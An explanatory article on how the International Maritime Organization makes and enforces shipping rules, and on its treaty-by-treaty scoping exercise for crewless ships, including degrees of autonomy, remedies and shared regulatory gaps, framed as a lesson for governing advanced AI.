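# How the International Maritime Organization Wrote Rules for Autonomous Ships, and What That Shows About Governing Advanced AI

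## The International Maritime Organization and how its rules become binding

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency that writes international shipping rules on safety, security, pollution and liability. States agreed on its founding treaty in Geneva in 1948, and the IMO first met in January 1959. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for ships that can sail without a crew. That work started in 2017 with a review of which existing treaties would not work for ships with nobody on board, and a binding version of the code is due in 2032. This history is relevant to whether existing treaty bodies can adapt to advanced AI in time or whether governments need new ones.

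The IMO has 176 member states, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Sixty-six intergovernmental organisations attend as observers, and 85 non-governmental organisations, mostly industry, professional and environmental bodies, have consultative status. Each member state has one vote whatever the size of its fleet, as The Nautical Institute's *The IMO* explains (the institute is one of the professional bodies with consultative status). Budget contributions, however, depend mainly on the tonnage of each state's merchant fleet.

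### Committees, sub-committees and groups

All member states sit in the Assembly, which meets every two years to set the work programme and budget. A Council of 40 elected states supervises the work between meetings. Five committees, each open to every member, develop the rules, and three matter for autonomous ships. The Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), which the IMO ranks as its highest technical body, deals with the construction, equipment, manning and navigation of ships. "MSC 111" refers to its 111th session. The Legal Committee handles liability and compensation. It dates from 1967, when the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* raised unsettled legal questions. The Facilitation Committee tries to cut the paperwork that ships face in port.

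Seven sub-committees do the technical work for the MSC and the IMO's marine environment committee, including one on ship systems and equipment, one on training and watchkeeping, and one on navigation. Under the committees' working rules, set out in the IMO's *Organization and method of work of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2025), the committees make policy and the sub-committees handle only technical matters. Once a parent committee has decided that a rule is necessary, a sub-committee should not normally reopen that question.

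Smaller groups do most of the drafting. A working group works out the text during a session. No session may have more than three working groups, partly because small delegations struggle to staff them and partly because they work without interpreters. A drafting group tidies the wording, and a correspondence group, led by one country, continues the work between sessions. The Secretariat, about 300 international staff in London under a Secretary-General, prepares the papers and checks that proposals are complete.

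### Conventions and codes

More than 50 conventions and agreements are in the IMO's care, by the count in the IMO's *Conventions*, its guide to how its treaties come about. A convention is a treaty, and it binds only the states that have formally accepted it. Three IMO conventions come up constantly with autonomous ships:

- The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974, or SOLAS, is the main treaty on ship safety. It covers construction, equipment and operation.
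- The 1978 convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers, or STCW, lays down what seafarers must know and how they must keep watch.
- The 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea, or COLREG, contains the traffic rules: who gives way, at what speed, with which lights.

The fourth treaty is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which sets out in general terms what states may do at sea and what duties they have to one another there. It is not an IMO treaty, so the IMO cannot amend it, and IMO rules have to fit within it.

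A code is a detailed rulebook that is only advisory on its own. It becomes binding on every party to a convention when that convention contains a clause making it mandatory. The International Life-Saving Appliance Code (LSA Code), which covers lifeboats, rafts and similar equipment, is binding through a regulation in chapter III of SOLAS. The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code) has no such clause yet, so states may choose whether to apply it. The MSC dealt with both codes in the same ten days of May 2026.

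### One rule from start to finish

The LSA Code amendments from that session show the whole procedure. A free-fall lifeboat sits on a ramp and drops into the sea with its crew strapped in. SOLAS requires regular tests of the release mechanism, and crews may do these without launching the boat by using restraining gear, such as wires, to hold it in place. After a free-fall lifeboat accidentally came loose on the ship *Aquarosa*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau recommended that designers of this gear allow for the shock load as well as the boat's dead weight. At the time, the LSA Code required only that a test without launching be possible and contained nothing about the gear.

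New work at the IMO begins with a proposal for an "output", an item that one or more IMO bodies undertake to deliver. Only a committee can accept one, and a non-governmental organisation needs member states as co-sponsors. The sponsors must show that the work is needed, and a group of committee and sub-committee chairs assesses their case before the session. The proposal in this case was Marshall Islands et al.'s *Arrangements used in the operational testing of free-fall lifeboat release systems* (2019). Two states, the Marshall Islands and New Zealand, sponsored it with ten industry and professional bodies. They thought two sessions would be enough and aimed for a rule to enter into force on 1 January 2024.

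MSC 101 accepted the output in June 2019 and assigned it to the Sub-Committee on Ship Systems and Equipment. An accepted output normally goes on a list for a later two-year work period, and the sub-committee takes it up when it has room. The sub-committee did not discuss this one until March 2024, two months after the finished rule was supposed to take effect.

The sub-committee moved quickly once it took up the matter. It had two drafts, one from the Marshall Islands and its partners and one from China, which had also run a prototype test. The IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2024) describes disagreements such as whether the calculation should assume a fully loaded boat or one with three people in it, and whether gear that a crew fits for an hour and then removes needs to resist corrosion. The sub-committee set up a working group, gave it all the papers and chose the Marshall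 Islands text as the base.

A question later arose about whether the new requirements applied to lifeboats already in service. The 2019 proposal had been about new ships, but the committee's decision referred to "all ships". In *Clarification of the scope of application of the draft amendments* (2024), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), one of the original sponsors, asked for an answer and argued that nobody had intended a retroactive rule. The draft that the sub-committee agreed in February 2025 applied to new free-fall lifeboats from 1 January 2031, according to the IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Systems and Equipment, 11th session (SSE 11)* (2025).

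MSC 110 approved the draft in June 2025, the IMO circulated it to governments that autumn, and MSC 111 adopted it in May 2026. For adoption, the committee meets in an "expanded" form that includes any SOLAS parties that are not IMO members. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that 125 SOLAS parties were present and that the decision was unanimous. The committee left out a new table on the code's scope of application and deferred it to the next session, because the drafting group had noticed that it might have unintended effects on existing ships.

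The rest counts as accepted on 1 July 2027, unless enough states object first, and enters into force on 1 January 2028. That is almost nine years after the rule was proposed, although the sub-committee finished its work in two sessions, as the rule's sponsors had predicted.

### Tacit acceptance

Under the procedure that the IMO calls tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless enough states object first. Under early shipping conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had explicitly accepted it, and most governments never got round to doing so. The IMO adopted amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. States had to adopt a new convention in 1974 to bring them in.

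The 1974 convention reversed the default. An amendment to most of its technical annex enters into force on a fixed date unless one of two groups objects in time:

- more than one third of the parties, or
- parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least 50% of the world's gross tonnage.

The standard period for objections is two years. According to the treaty text on the legal database i-law, the expanded committee can set a different period of at least one year by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. It chose a little over thirteen months for the lifeboat amendments.

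A government that does nothing is therefore bound, and states that want to stop a rule must act to do so. Under the tonnage test, a minority of states with very large registers could also block an amendment that most parties support. Neither test matters much when the states have already agreed at the meeting, as all 125 did in May 2026, so the main bargaining happens before adoption.

Tacit acceptance does not cover the articles of SOLAS or chapter I of its annex. It also does not cover new conventions, which governments still have to accept one by one. The IMO can avoid the wait for those acceptances by making a code binding through an amendment to SOLAS, and it plans to do this for autonomous ships by adding a new chapter.

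### The four-year cycle

A SOLAS amendment can enter into force 18 months after adoption, with a year for objections and six months more, but most amendments wait for a common date. The IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (MSC.1/Circ.1481, 2014) sets out a four-year cycle for these dates. The committee had agreed on such a cycle long before, let it lapse, and brought it back in May 2014. The first two dates under the revived cycle were 1 January 2020 and 1 January 2024, and the next fall in 2028 and 2032.

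An amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates takes effect on the next one. The cut-off for 2028 was 1 July 2026, and the lifeboat amendments were adopted about six weeks before it. An amendment on the ladders and other gear that pilots use to board ships, which MSC 110 adopted nearly a year earlier, takes effect on the same day as the lifeboat amendments. The committee encouraged states to apply the pilot rules early in the IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025). The table that MSC 111 postponed missed the cut-off for 2028 and would ordinarily take effect in 2032, when the binding code on autonomous ships is also due to take effect.

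The code on dangerous goods is an exception, with its own cycle. The guidance also allows faster action in exceptional circumstances and gives two examples. One is a serious accident or near miss that is likely to recur across much of the world fleet, where the present rules are inadequate or missing. The other is a change in another body's rules that cannot wait. The guidance does not list fast technical change as an example.

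### Who enforces the rules

The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Enforcement falls first to the flag State, the country where the ship is registered. The flag State certifies the ship, sets the penalties for breaches and is responsible for punishing offences on the high seas. It also has to put the treaty into its own law, since a convention directly binds only governments. Britain's regulations contain an "ambulatory reference", a clause that refers to the treaty as amended from time to time, so that Parliament need not act again for every change (government notice *MIN 704(M) Amendments to SOLAS Chapter II-1*, 2023).

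Classification societies do much of the surveying. These are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and, as "recognized organizations", inspect them on behalf of flag States. They therefore help shape the rules, as IACS did with the lifeboats, and also check compliance with them. The IMO audits their rules for building bulk carriers and oil tankers. The audits that MSC 111 approved covered 14 societies. One of them, Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, had resolved ten earlier failings but had to submit a plan to correct a new one.

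The last check is in port, where inspectors normally accept a foreign ship's certificates as proof that it meets the standard. If they have clear grounds to believe the ship does not match its papers, SOLAS obliges them to keep it from sailing until it can do so without danger to the people on board. A ship whose flag State is lax can thus still be detained in a foreign port. Training is a partial exception to the IMO's lack of power. Since 1997, governments have had to report to the MSC on how they train and certify seafarers, and the committee judges whether they meet STCW.

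### Ships without a crew

An autonomous ship, which the IMO calls a "maritime autonomous surface ship" (MASS), can operate to some degree without human interaction. The term covers ordinary crewed ships with software that helps the officers make decisions, ships controlled remotely with or without seafarers aboard, and ships whose operating system makes the decisions itself. States had written the existing conventions with a crew in mind, and the IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists requirements that reflect this, covering manual controls, bridge alarms, firefighting, securing cargo, watchkeeping, and documents that must be on board. If no one is on the bridge to hear an alarm, the alarm requirement might prohibit the ship, not apply to it, or be one that an operator ashore could satisfy. It was also unclear who the "master" of such a ship would be, and whether the operator ashore counted as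 a seafarer.

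## How the scoping exercise tested each convention

The IMO's safety treaties contain hundreds of rules like the one on bridge alarms, and whether each forbids a crewless ship depends on its exact wording. Between 2018 and 2021, volunteer governments therefore reviewed the treaties provision by provision in a "regulatory scoping exercise". They were to find out how far the existing rules could accommodate autonomous ships and leave the drafting of new ones for later. Delegates of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), to which seafarers' unions belong, wrote in the ITF's *Report of ISWG MASS 1* (2019) that they knew of no precedent to plan from. The IMO's Legal and Facilitation Committees have since used a similar method on their own treaties, according to the Finnish ARPA project's *Upcoming MASS Legislation*.

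### What the reviewers started from

The MSC first decided which instruments to review. The framework it approved in December 2018, printed in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its One Hundredth Session* (2018), lists 14 binding instruments on safety and security. They include SOLAS, STCW, COLREG and the conventions on search and rescue, tonnage measurement and load lines (marks showing how deep a ship may sit in the water). Reviewers were to read these regulation by regulation and to consult the codes under them only as far as needed to see the effect. They could look at non-binding parts where the binding text was hard to understand alone. When the MSC approved the framework, six of the 14 had no reviewer: the tonnage convention, two protocols to SOLAS and three agreements on particular kinds of passenger ship. Liberia later took on the tonnage convention, and the other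 five are missing from the final list of 2021.

The working definition of an autonomous ship, one that can operate to some degree without human interaction, covers nearly any modern ship, so the MSC divided the field into four degrees of autonomy:

- **Degree One:** seafarers aboard operate the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, but the crew is ready to take control.
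- **Degree Two:** people control the ship from another location, and seafarers aboard can take over.
- **Degree Three:** people control the ship from another location, and there are no seafarers aboard.
- **Degree Four:** the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The MSC added that the degrees are not a hierarchy and that a ship may operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. For instance, a ship could leave harbour with its crew in control and hand over to an operator ashore in open water.

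### The two steps

Before approving the method, the MSC had a correspondence group try it on a few rules. According to the IMO's announcement (2018), these included the SOLAS rules on recovering people from the water and on carrying navigational equipment, and the load lines rule on information for the master.

In step one the reviewer gives each regulation one of four letters, separately for each degree:

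- **A:** the rule applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- **B:** the rule applies, does not prevent operation and needs no action.
- **C:** the rule applies and does not prevent operation, but may need amending or clarifying, or may contain gaps.
- **D:** the rule has no application to autonomous ships.

For each regulation, the form has one row for each of the four degrees, with space for the letter and the reasoning. The choice between A and C can be close. If "bridge" in an alarm rule means a room on the ship where someone stands watch, a ship without a crew cannot comply, so the rule gets an A. If a control room ashore might count as a bridge, the rule gets a C.

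In step two the reviewer chooses a remedy, or a combination of remedies:

- **I:** use an equivalence that the treaty already allows, meaning a different arrangement that is just as safe, or agree on an interpretation of the existing words.
- **II:** amend the existing instrument.
- **III:** develop a new instrument.
- **IV:** none of these.

Reviewers chose remedies for a whole chapter, code or convention at a time. Under the framework, they were to keep this analysis "high level" and not repeat the rule-by-rule reading.

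### Volunteers, comments and a locked website

A member state could volunteer for a treaty, for one chapter or for particular degrees, with priority for degrees Two and Three. States could also work as a group, but only one of them could enter text. The Secretariat built a website for the work inside the IMO's shipping database, and the framework laid down this sequence:

1. The volunteer enters letters and explanations, and the site then locks them.
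2. Every IMO member, including the observer organisations, may mark an entry "agree" or "disagree". A member that disagrees should explain why and give the letter it prefers. Each member has one comment per regulation and degree, with a limit on length.
3. After about two months the site closes to comments and shows how many members agreed and disagreed. The volunteer revises the entries and writes a summary.
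4. The committee, or a working group acting for it, goes over the summaries, makes final changes and authorises step two.
5. The same sequence repeats for the remedies, with one comment per member on each analysis.

According to the ITF, a working group finished step one for 23 treaties and codes in September 2019. The MSC was due to conclude the exercise in May 2020, but the pandemic delayed this by a year.

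Some members disputed the ratings in their comments. One wanted changes to the convention on safe containers because ship and port would have to communicate through a remote control centre. The reviewer replied that the convention has no rule on such communication and kept the rating at IV. Britain disputed the B given to a tonnage regulation on calculating a ship's volume. Members who disagreed were supposed to give a reason, but the outcome that the IMO approved in 2021 still lists Britain's reason as something to find out.

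Taking part in the exercise required staff. The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA) represents ships' captains, whose job was at the centre of the review, but its *MSC 100 Report* said it could not follow the papers and the groups unless someone volunteered to do it. The workload was also substantial for governments and the Secretariat, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee Gives New Guidance for Vessel Autonomy*.

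The letters for individual regulations stayed on the website, which is open only to IMO members. The published outcome mentions letters only where no action was necessary, and all of those are B or D. Outsiders therefore can't count how many rules were an A, which a shipbuilder might want to know first.

### One chapter through all four degrees

Chapter II-1 of SOLAS covers a ship's structure, stability, machinery and electrical installations. France reviewed it, and the IMO's outcome lists the regulations under each remedy. The counts in the table leave out regulations 2 and 3, which contain definitions and would need new entries for terms such as "remote control centre".

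| Degree | Regulations with a gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | IV |
| Two | 23 | II |
| Three and Four | 50 | II or III |

At degree One the crew is still in charge, and France rated every regulation B or D.

At degree Two the person in control may be ashore, so the rules about the bridge and the master cause problems. Fifteen regulations, including regulation 29 on steering gear, mention alarms, indicators or controls on the bridge, or communication with it. France proposed a definition to make clear that a remote control centre can stand in for the bridge. Four regulations (5, 5-1, 8-1 and 28) concern information on board for the master, and regulations 20, 23 and 24 require the master or the officer of the watch to act. For these, the amendment would allow for a master who may or may not be on the ship.

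With nobody aboard, the list more than doubles. Twenty-one regulations involve manual operation on the ship, including regulation 3-4 on emergency towing. Eight regulations raise a problem about information for the master, up from four. Other rules assume that people live on board. Regulation 3-3 requires safe access to the bow for the crew, regulation 38 requires an alarm in the engineers' quarters, and regulation 32 mentions a gauge glass that someone reads directly. Regulations 42, 42-1 and 43 cover emergency power and lighting for evacuating the crew. Regulations 6 and 7.3 account for the crew's presence in the stability calculation.

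To fix this, France suggested that the IMO could either amend each rule to allow for a ship with no crew and no master, or write a separate instrument, which France thought would be less complex because so many regulations were involved. Some matters needed new text either way, because the chapter had nothing on the equipment and staffing of a remote control centre or on its communication links.

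The remedy shifted toward a new instrument because of the number of problems. France did not identify any single regulation that was impossible to amend. It also gave degrees Three and Four one joint entry. For rules on construction, what mattered was that nobody was aboard, whether a person ashore or the ship's software was in control.

### What reading rule by rule catches and misses

Because the form had a row for every regulation, the reviewers found obstacles to crewless ships that few experts would think to list, such as the gauge glass and the crew's place in a stability calculation. Most experts would name only the lookout and the master. Reading every regulation also revealed 11 gaps that several treaties share, and this repetition was the main argument for dealing with them together in one new code.

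The method is weaker at catching what the texts leave unstated. Japan, which reviewed fire safety and cargo, observed that all IMO instruments assume a master on board, even where they never mention one. A reviewer who searches for the word "master" will not find that assumption in any particular rule. The letters also don't fit a rule that has become pointless. The load lines convention requires guard rails to protect the crew, and a ship without a crew could comply by fitting them even though nobody would need them. India, which reviewed the convention, could only note that the IMO would have to decide whether to keep requiring the rails. Missing rules are even harder to record because the form lists only existing ones, although members could comment on gaps in general.

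Relying on volunteers also left gaps. At the last meeting, in May 2021, the working group noticed that nobody had analysed the STCW chapter on watchkeeping. The group's report, *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (IMO, 2021), explains that the review had concentrated on training and certification and that watchkeeping would need its own analysis later.

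Step two was meant to choose a remedy, but its results were vaguer than step one's and often left the choice open. For many chapters, Japan entered "II and/or III", each time explaining that the best remedy might only become clear once states discussed actual amendments.

The categories also blurred whether an instrument's own text must change and whether something new must be written elsewhere. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code governs how shipping companies manage safety. Its detailed entry lists III at degrees Three and Four, while the summary table lists IV throughout and puts the code among instruments that need no significant action. Some delegations wanted a higher priority for the code. According to the IMO's report of the meeting, the majority refused, partly on the ground that step two had shown the code to be usable without major amendment. Both entries can be right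 if III means that someone must write a new code and IV means that the ISM Code itself can stay as it is. A body copying the method would do better to have reviewers record the two judgments separately.

The method can still lead to different answers. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the Legal Committee concluded autonomous ships could fit within its conventions without major adjustments or a new instrument. The MSC, by contrast, preferred a new code.

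### Eleven assumptions

The framework of 2018 gave reviewers definitions but no list of assumptions. They made their own as they went along, and the final outcome collects 11 of them, each with the instruments it applies to. The working group was still adding some in May 2021. The reviewers had not agreed on a common set, and the differences matter:

- For life-saving equipment, navigation and load lines, degree Four meant that there was no crew on board. For fire safety and cargo, people might stay aboard at degrees Three and Four during berthing, cargo handling and anchoring, and at degree Four a person supervised the ship remotely.
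- The reviewer of the code on accident investigation assumed that a degree Three or Four ship becomes degree Two as soon as it has certified seafarers aboard.
- The reviewers of the security and polar chapters assumed that ships cannot carry passengers without seafarers aboard. The reviewers of the life-saving chapter treated the evacuation of passengers from such a ship as one of the main reasons for a new instrument.

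A degree Four rating in one chapter may therefore apply to a different kind of ship from the same rating in another, and the summary tables do not show the difference.

The United States handled an open question better in its review of STCW. Whether a remote operator is a seafarer was outside the scope of the exercise, so the review worked out the consequences of both answers. At degree Three, if the operator is a seafarer, states can adapt the convention through equivalences or amendments (I or II). If not, new provisions are necessary, in another existing instrument or a new one (III). This takes more work than fixing one assumption, but it shows the committee what rule changes each answer would require.

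### Why four degrees proved awkward

The definitions of degrees One to Three depend on who is aboard and where the controls are. The definition of degree Four depends on who makes the decisions, and it doesn't specify whether anyone is aboard. The ITF's delegates had already pointed this out in 2019, noting that seafarers with specific duties might still be on an "unmanned" ship. The line between degrees Three and Four was also unclear. Norway, reviewing safety management, counted a ship that runs automatically as degree Three if someone elsewhere could intervene. Under Japan's assumption about remote supervision, much the same ship would be degree Four.

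Degree One, by contrast, covered too much. China, which reviewed the navigation chapter, treated a degree One ship as a conventional ship with some extra functions and did not examine the functions individually because they were too diverse. It still concluded that the chapter would need amending, for example to allow the bridge to be unmanned part of the time. Most other reviewers saw nothing to change at degree One.

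The classification societies published the fullest criticism. IACS's *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021), a submission to MSC 103, noted that reviewers had developed their own assumptions and interpretations. IACS wanted the IMO to re-evaluate the degrees with a focus on functions, such as lookout or steering, and to write requirements for each function in which a machine replaces a human or an operator ashore replaces someone on board. It also suggested breaking each task into four phases (situational awareness, analysis of alternatives, decision and action) and specifying which phases people perform and which machines perform. It warned against amending SOLAS chapter by chapter, because most of the world's ships would be conventional for a long time and large-scale changes could cause confusion for them.

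The criticism of the degrees is sound for writing technical requirements, because software may keep a ship's lookout while engineers aboard run the machinery. It matters less for the review, because most of the gaps in the construction chapter depended on whether people were aboard, which degrees One to Three capture, and rating every function separately would have multiplied an already heavy workload.

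The working group accepted most of these points without redoing the exercise. It said the assumptions held only for the exercise, and it preferred a single new instrument to piecemeal amendments. Several delegations wanted to prioritize common terminology. The group thought a complete glossary written in advance would rest on vague assumptions, but it agreed that the definition of an autonomous ship and the degrees of autonomy should come first. The drafters of the new code did not follow that order. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, reports that their correspondence group was to consider changing the definition and the degrees only if time allowed. IACS (2026) records that the MSC agreed on other working terms in June 2023, including "modes of operation" and "operational envelope".

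## Which conventions autonomy breaks

The MSC approved the results of the exercise in May 2021. They cover 41 instruments, counting each chapter of SOLAS as one. The committee classed 21 as high priority, 8 as medium and 12 as low, according to tables in the IMO's outcome document. The high-priority group contains ten chapters of SOLAS, along with COLREG, STCW and the conventions on load lines, tonnage, and search and rescue. Most of the medium group are codes on matters such as grain cargoes, stability and accident investigation. The low group, which includes the codes on surveys, fire tests and life-saving equipment, needed no significant action.

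"Priority" here means the order in which the IMO would amend the instruments if it decided to do so one by one. Priority is a poor guide to how much a treaty would have to change. The tonnage convention is high priority, but Liberia, which reviewed it, expected agreed interpretations of words such as "master", "crew" and "passenger" to deal with most of the convention's problems.

The remedies are a better guide. At degree One, with the crew in charge, 35 of the 41 instruments needed no change. At degree Two, with the crew still aboard but someone elsewhere in control, only 13 needed none, followed by 12 at degree Three and 14 at degree Four. The biggest break therefore comes when control moves off the ship, while the crew is still aboard. Japan pointed out that every IMO instrument presupposes a master on board, which explains much of this, because at degree Two the master may already be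 ashore.

Taking the crew off changed the remedy for six instruments. Moving from an operator ashore to a fully autonomous ship changed it for only three: COLREG, STCW and STCW's sister convention for fishing vessels. These counts leave out some of the added problems, because an instrument can develop more gaps while its remedy stays the same. For fire safety, Japan gave the same remedy at degrees Two and Three, but its list of gaps grew from three to eight.

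| Instrument | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS III, life-saving | none | amend or new | new | new |
| SOLAS V, navigation | amend | amend or new | new | new |
| SOLAS IX, safety management | none | new | new | new |
| COLREG, collisions | interpret | interpret or amend | interpret or amend | amend |
| STCW, training | interpret or amend | interpret, amend or new | interpret, amend or new | none |
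| Search and rescue | none | amend | amend | amend |

In the table, "interpret" covers agreed interpretations and equivalent arrangements, "amend" means changing the existing text, and "new" means creating a new instrument. Where a cell lists more than one option, the reviewers also allowed combining them.

The row for safety management makes the problem look worse than it is. Chapter IX requires shipping companies to run a safety management system. Norway found that the chapter's gaps, such as the remote control centre and cybersecurity, also appear in other treaties, and it chose a new instrument for consistency with them. Norway's detailed entry for degree Two is "none", on condition that a new code deals with those gaps.

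### Life-saving and rescue

Chapter III of SOLAS, which covers lifeboats, drills and evacuation, relies on trained people to lower the boats, take charge of them and direct everyone else. The Netherlands reviewed the chapter and found that degree Two mainly raised questions of command. The seafarers would have to run an evacuation while talking to an operator elsewhere, and the master might be on board or with the operator.

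With no crew aboard, nobody could launch a lifeboat or supervise passengers. The Netherlands concluded that amendments to existing rules, or equivalents, could not solve this problem, which needed "principle assumptions and new concept thinking". The LSA Code, which covers the equipment itself, is in the low-priority group because a lifeboat that meets the code is just as sound on a crewless ship.

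Helping other people in an emergency is a harder problem. Under SOLAS, a master who learns of people in distress at sea must go to their help, and chapter III requires ships to carry a rescue boat and a line-throwing appliance, which shoots a rope across to another vessel. All of this needs crew on deck. The Netherlands asked how a ship without a crew could assist another ship or recover people from the water, and what its rescue boat would be for.

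France and Spain met the same problem from the other side when they reviewed the 1979 convention on search and rescue, under which coastal states organise rescues. They asked whether an autonomous ship could:

- serve as a search and rescue facility,
- coordinate other ships at the scene, or
- act as an alerting post.

They also found a mismatch in the convention's definitions. A vessel can be in distress as well as a person, but "rescue" means retrieving persons. A sinking crewless ship may therefore count as in distress although there is nobody to rescue.

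France and Spain still thought that the rescue system as a whole could cope, and that amendments would be enough. They also checked how easily the amendments could pass, and found that none of the gaps lay in the six paragraphs of the convention that fall outside tacit acceptance. No other reviewer recorded such a check, though the answer directly affects how long it takes to fix a convention. However, merchant ships are often the nearest help in mid-ocean, and the entry doesn't estimate how many potential rescuers would disappear if crewless ships became common.

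### Navigation, radio and fire

China reviewed chapter V, on the safety of navigation, and found seven gaps at degree Two, twelve at degree Three and ten at degree Four. It separated rules the IMO could amend from those the IMO would have to rebuild. At degree Three, the rules to rebuild concerned manning, bridge design and visibility, training and drills, and manual operation on board.

Chapter V limits how much of the sea ahead of the bow can be hidden from the bridge by the ship's structure and cargo. A camera on the mast could give a better view than any bridge window, but the rule is written for a person standing at a particular spot. The chapter also requires a regular emergency steering drill, which makes little sense with no one to practise it. At degree Four, China added maintenance and pilot transfer to the tasks that depend on people aboard. Pilots climb the ship's side on a ladder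 that the crew has rigged.

China saw a need for regulatory action even at degree One, where most reviewers saw none. It proposed a general principle for adopting automated functions, possibly in chapter I of SOLAS. That would be awkward because amendments to chapter I cannot take effect by tacit acceptance.

Radio raises similar problems. Chapter IV of SOLAS requires ships to keep a radio watch and to have qualified radio personnel, so Turkey, which reviewed the chapter, asked who would listen for distress calls and answer them. The chapter had never dealt with remote control, and Turkey thought a new instrument would be the best place for the technical requirements of control centres and any new radio frequencies.

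Fire is the clearest case of a task that people do with their hands. Chapter II-2 of SOLAS counts on a crew to fight a fire, to operate some of the equipment manually and to escape if they fail. Japan saw three ways of dealing with this:

- amend the rules one by one,
- use regulation 17 of the chapter, which already permits alternative designs, or
- write a new code with a new SOLAS chapter to make it binding.

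It left the choice open but warned against "easy measures" such as agreed interpretations, which it thought would create confusion and contradiction.

The exercise was meant to find rules that obstruct autonomous ships, but Japan also asked whether some rules would still be needed. If a ship is unmanned, nobody on board would be at risk from a fire, so some protections could be weaker. The IMO would have to decide how much the risk falls and how far to relax the rules in response. For cargo, Japan suggested that entirely different emergency procedures might suit an unmanned ship carrying nothing harmful to the marine environment.

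### Cargo, security and accident investigation

Autonomy also causes smaller problems in daily operations. During a voyage, seafarers inspect the lashings that hold cargo in place and deal with leaks and spills. Japan found that the cargo chapters, VI and VII, contained no procedure for a ship where nobody could do either.

Finland reviewed the two SOLAS chapters numbered XI. One requires ships to have a security alert system, which silently alerts the shore to an attack and must have an activation point on the bridge. Finland wanted the IMO to consider that activation point together with the rules for remote control. The other chapter requires ships to carry instruments for testing the air in enclosed spaces. Finland suggested that ports could provide these for unmanned ships instead.

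Under the code on accident investigation, a state with a substantial interest in an accident has a recognised role in the investigation. In its review of the code, Finland asked whether a country would count as substantially interested merely because the ship's control centre was there. For example, a ship registered in one country could sink off the coast of a second while an operator in a third was steering it. Finland also wanted an answer for degree Four, and it wanted the code's definition of "seafarer" to include people who operate the ship remotely.

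### The collision rules

Reviewers proposed milder changes to COLREG than to the SOLAS chapters. The Marshall Islands, which led the COLREG review, expected interpretations to suffice at degree One and amendments to be necessary at degree Four, and did not propose a new instrument at any degree. It considered the present rules still the reference point and wanted to keep as much of their content as possible.

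Its entry lists gaps in terminology, the role of the master, and lights, shapes and sound signals. (Shapes are black objects, such as balls and cones, that a ship hoists by day to signal its condition.) The entry adds the responsibility of the remote operator from degree Two and distress signals from degree Three. It also warns that new ways of keeping a bridge watch would lead to "distortion or a lack of clarity" but, unlike France's review of ship construction, does not list the rules concerned.

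Autonomous ships may conflict most obviously with Rules 5 and 2. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. The IMO could conceivably agree that cameras and microphones satisfy it. Rule 2 is harder, because it makes a ship and its owner, master and crew answerable for neglecting any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires. Seafarers and courts have worked out case by case what experienced people would have done, so a designer has no figure to test against, as there is when a sensor must meet a specified range.

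In COLREG, a vessel is "not under command" when an exceptional circumstance, such as an engine failure, prevents it from manoeuvring as the rules require. A crewless ship that is working normally does not fit this definition, though the phrase may suggest otherwise to a newcomer.

There is a strong case for leaving COLREG mostly unchanged. COLREG governs encounters between ships, and the officer of an ordinary ship has to be able to predict what the other vessel will do. If autonomous ships followed separate traffic rules, that officer would have to identify the type of ship before deciding how to act.

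### Training

STCW applies to "seafarers serving on board seagoing ships". At degrees Two and Three, the result of the United States' review depended on whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer. At degree Four, the United States entered "none" because there would be no trained seafarers on board.

That "none" means that STCW, the convention on competence at sea, has nobody left to apply to at degree Four, whereas the "none" for life-saving at degree One means that the existing rules work as they stand. Japan's reviews, though, assumed that a person ashore would still supervise a degree Four ship. If both the STCW finding and Japan's assumption are right, the supervisor of the most automated ships would be outside STCW, and the results table would not show it.

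When the MSC returned to the subject in June 2023, its working group reached a common position on training, certification and competency, according to MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* (2023).

### The eleven shared gaps

The same gaps appeared in different treaties, and the IMO collected them in a list of 11. The table shows how many instruments the list links to each gap. STCW and its code count as one instrument, as do the load lines convention and its protocol.

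| Shared gap | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Terminology | 15 |
| Meaning of "master", "crew" or "responsible person" | 13 |
| Remote control centre | 12 |
| Manual operations and alarms on the bridge | 7 |
| Tasks for people aboard, such as firefighting and maintenance | 5 |
| Remote operator as a seafarer | 4 |
| Certificates and manuals on board | 4 |
| Effects on search and rescue | 4 |
| Connectivity and cybersecurity | 3 |
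| Watchkeeping | 3 |
| Information that must be on board for safe operation | 2 |

These figures are minimums. France and Spain noted a reference to the master in the search and rescue convention, but the list does not include that convention under "master". Finland wanted rules on remote control centres because of the security chapter, but the list leaves that chapter out of the row for those centres. The list includes cybersecurity under radio, navigation and safety management but, oddly, not under the security chapter.

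The IMO acknowledged that some of the gaps were fundamental and others merely technical. It picked out three that might need a policy decision before anyone worked on individual treaties:

- **The master.** Many rules give duties or information to the master, the crew or a "responsible person". At degrees Three and Four the people in control may all be ashore, so the IMO had to define who fills these roles.
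- **The remote control centre.** This was a new concept for IMO treaties. It needed requirements for its functions, its operation and the way it monitors ships.
- **The remote operator.** The IMO called the operator's qualifications, responsibility and role one of the most complex issues. It had to decide whether the operator could be a seafarer.

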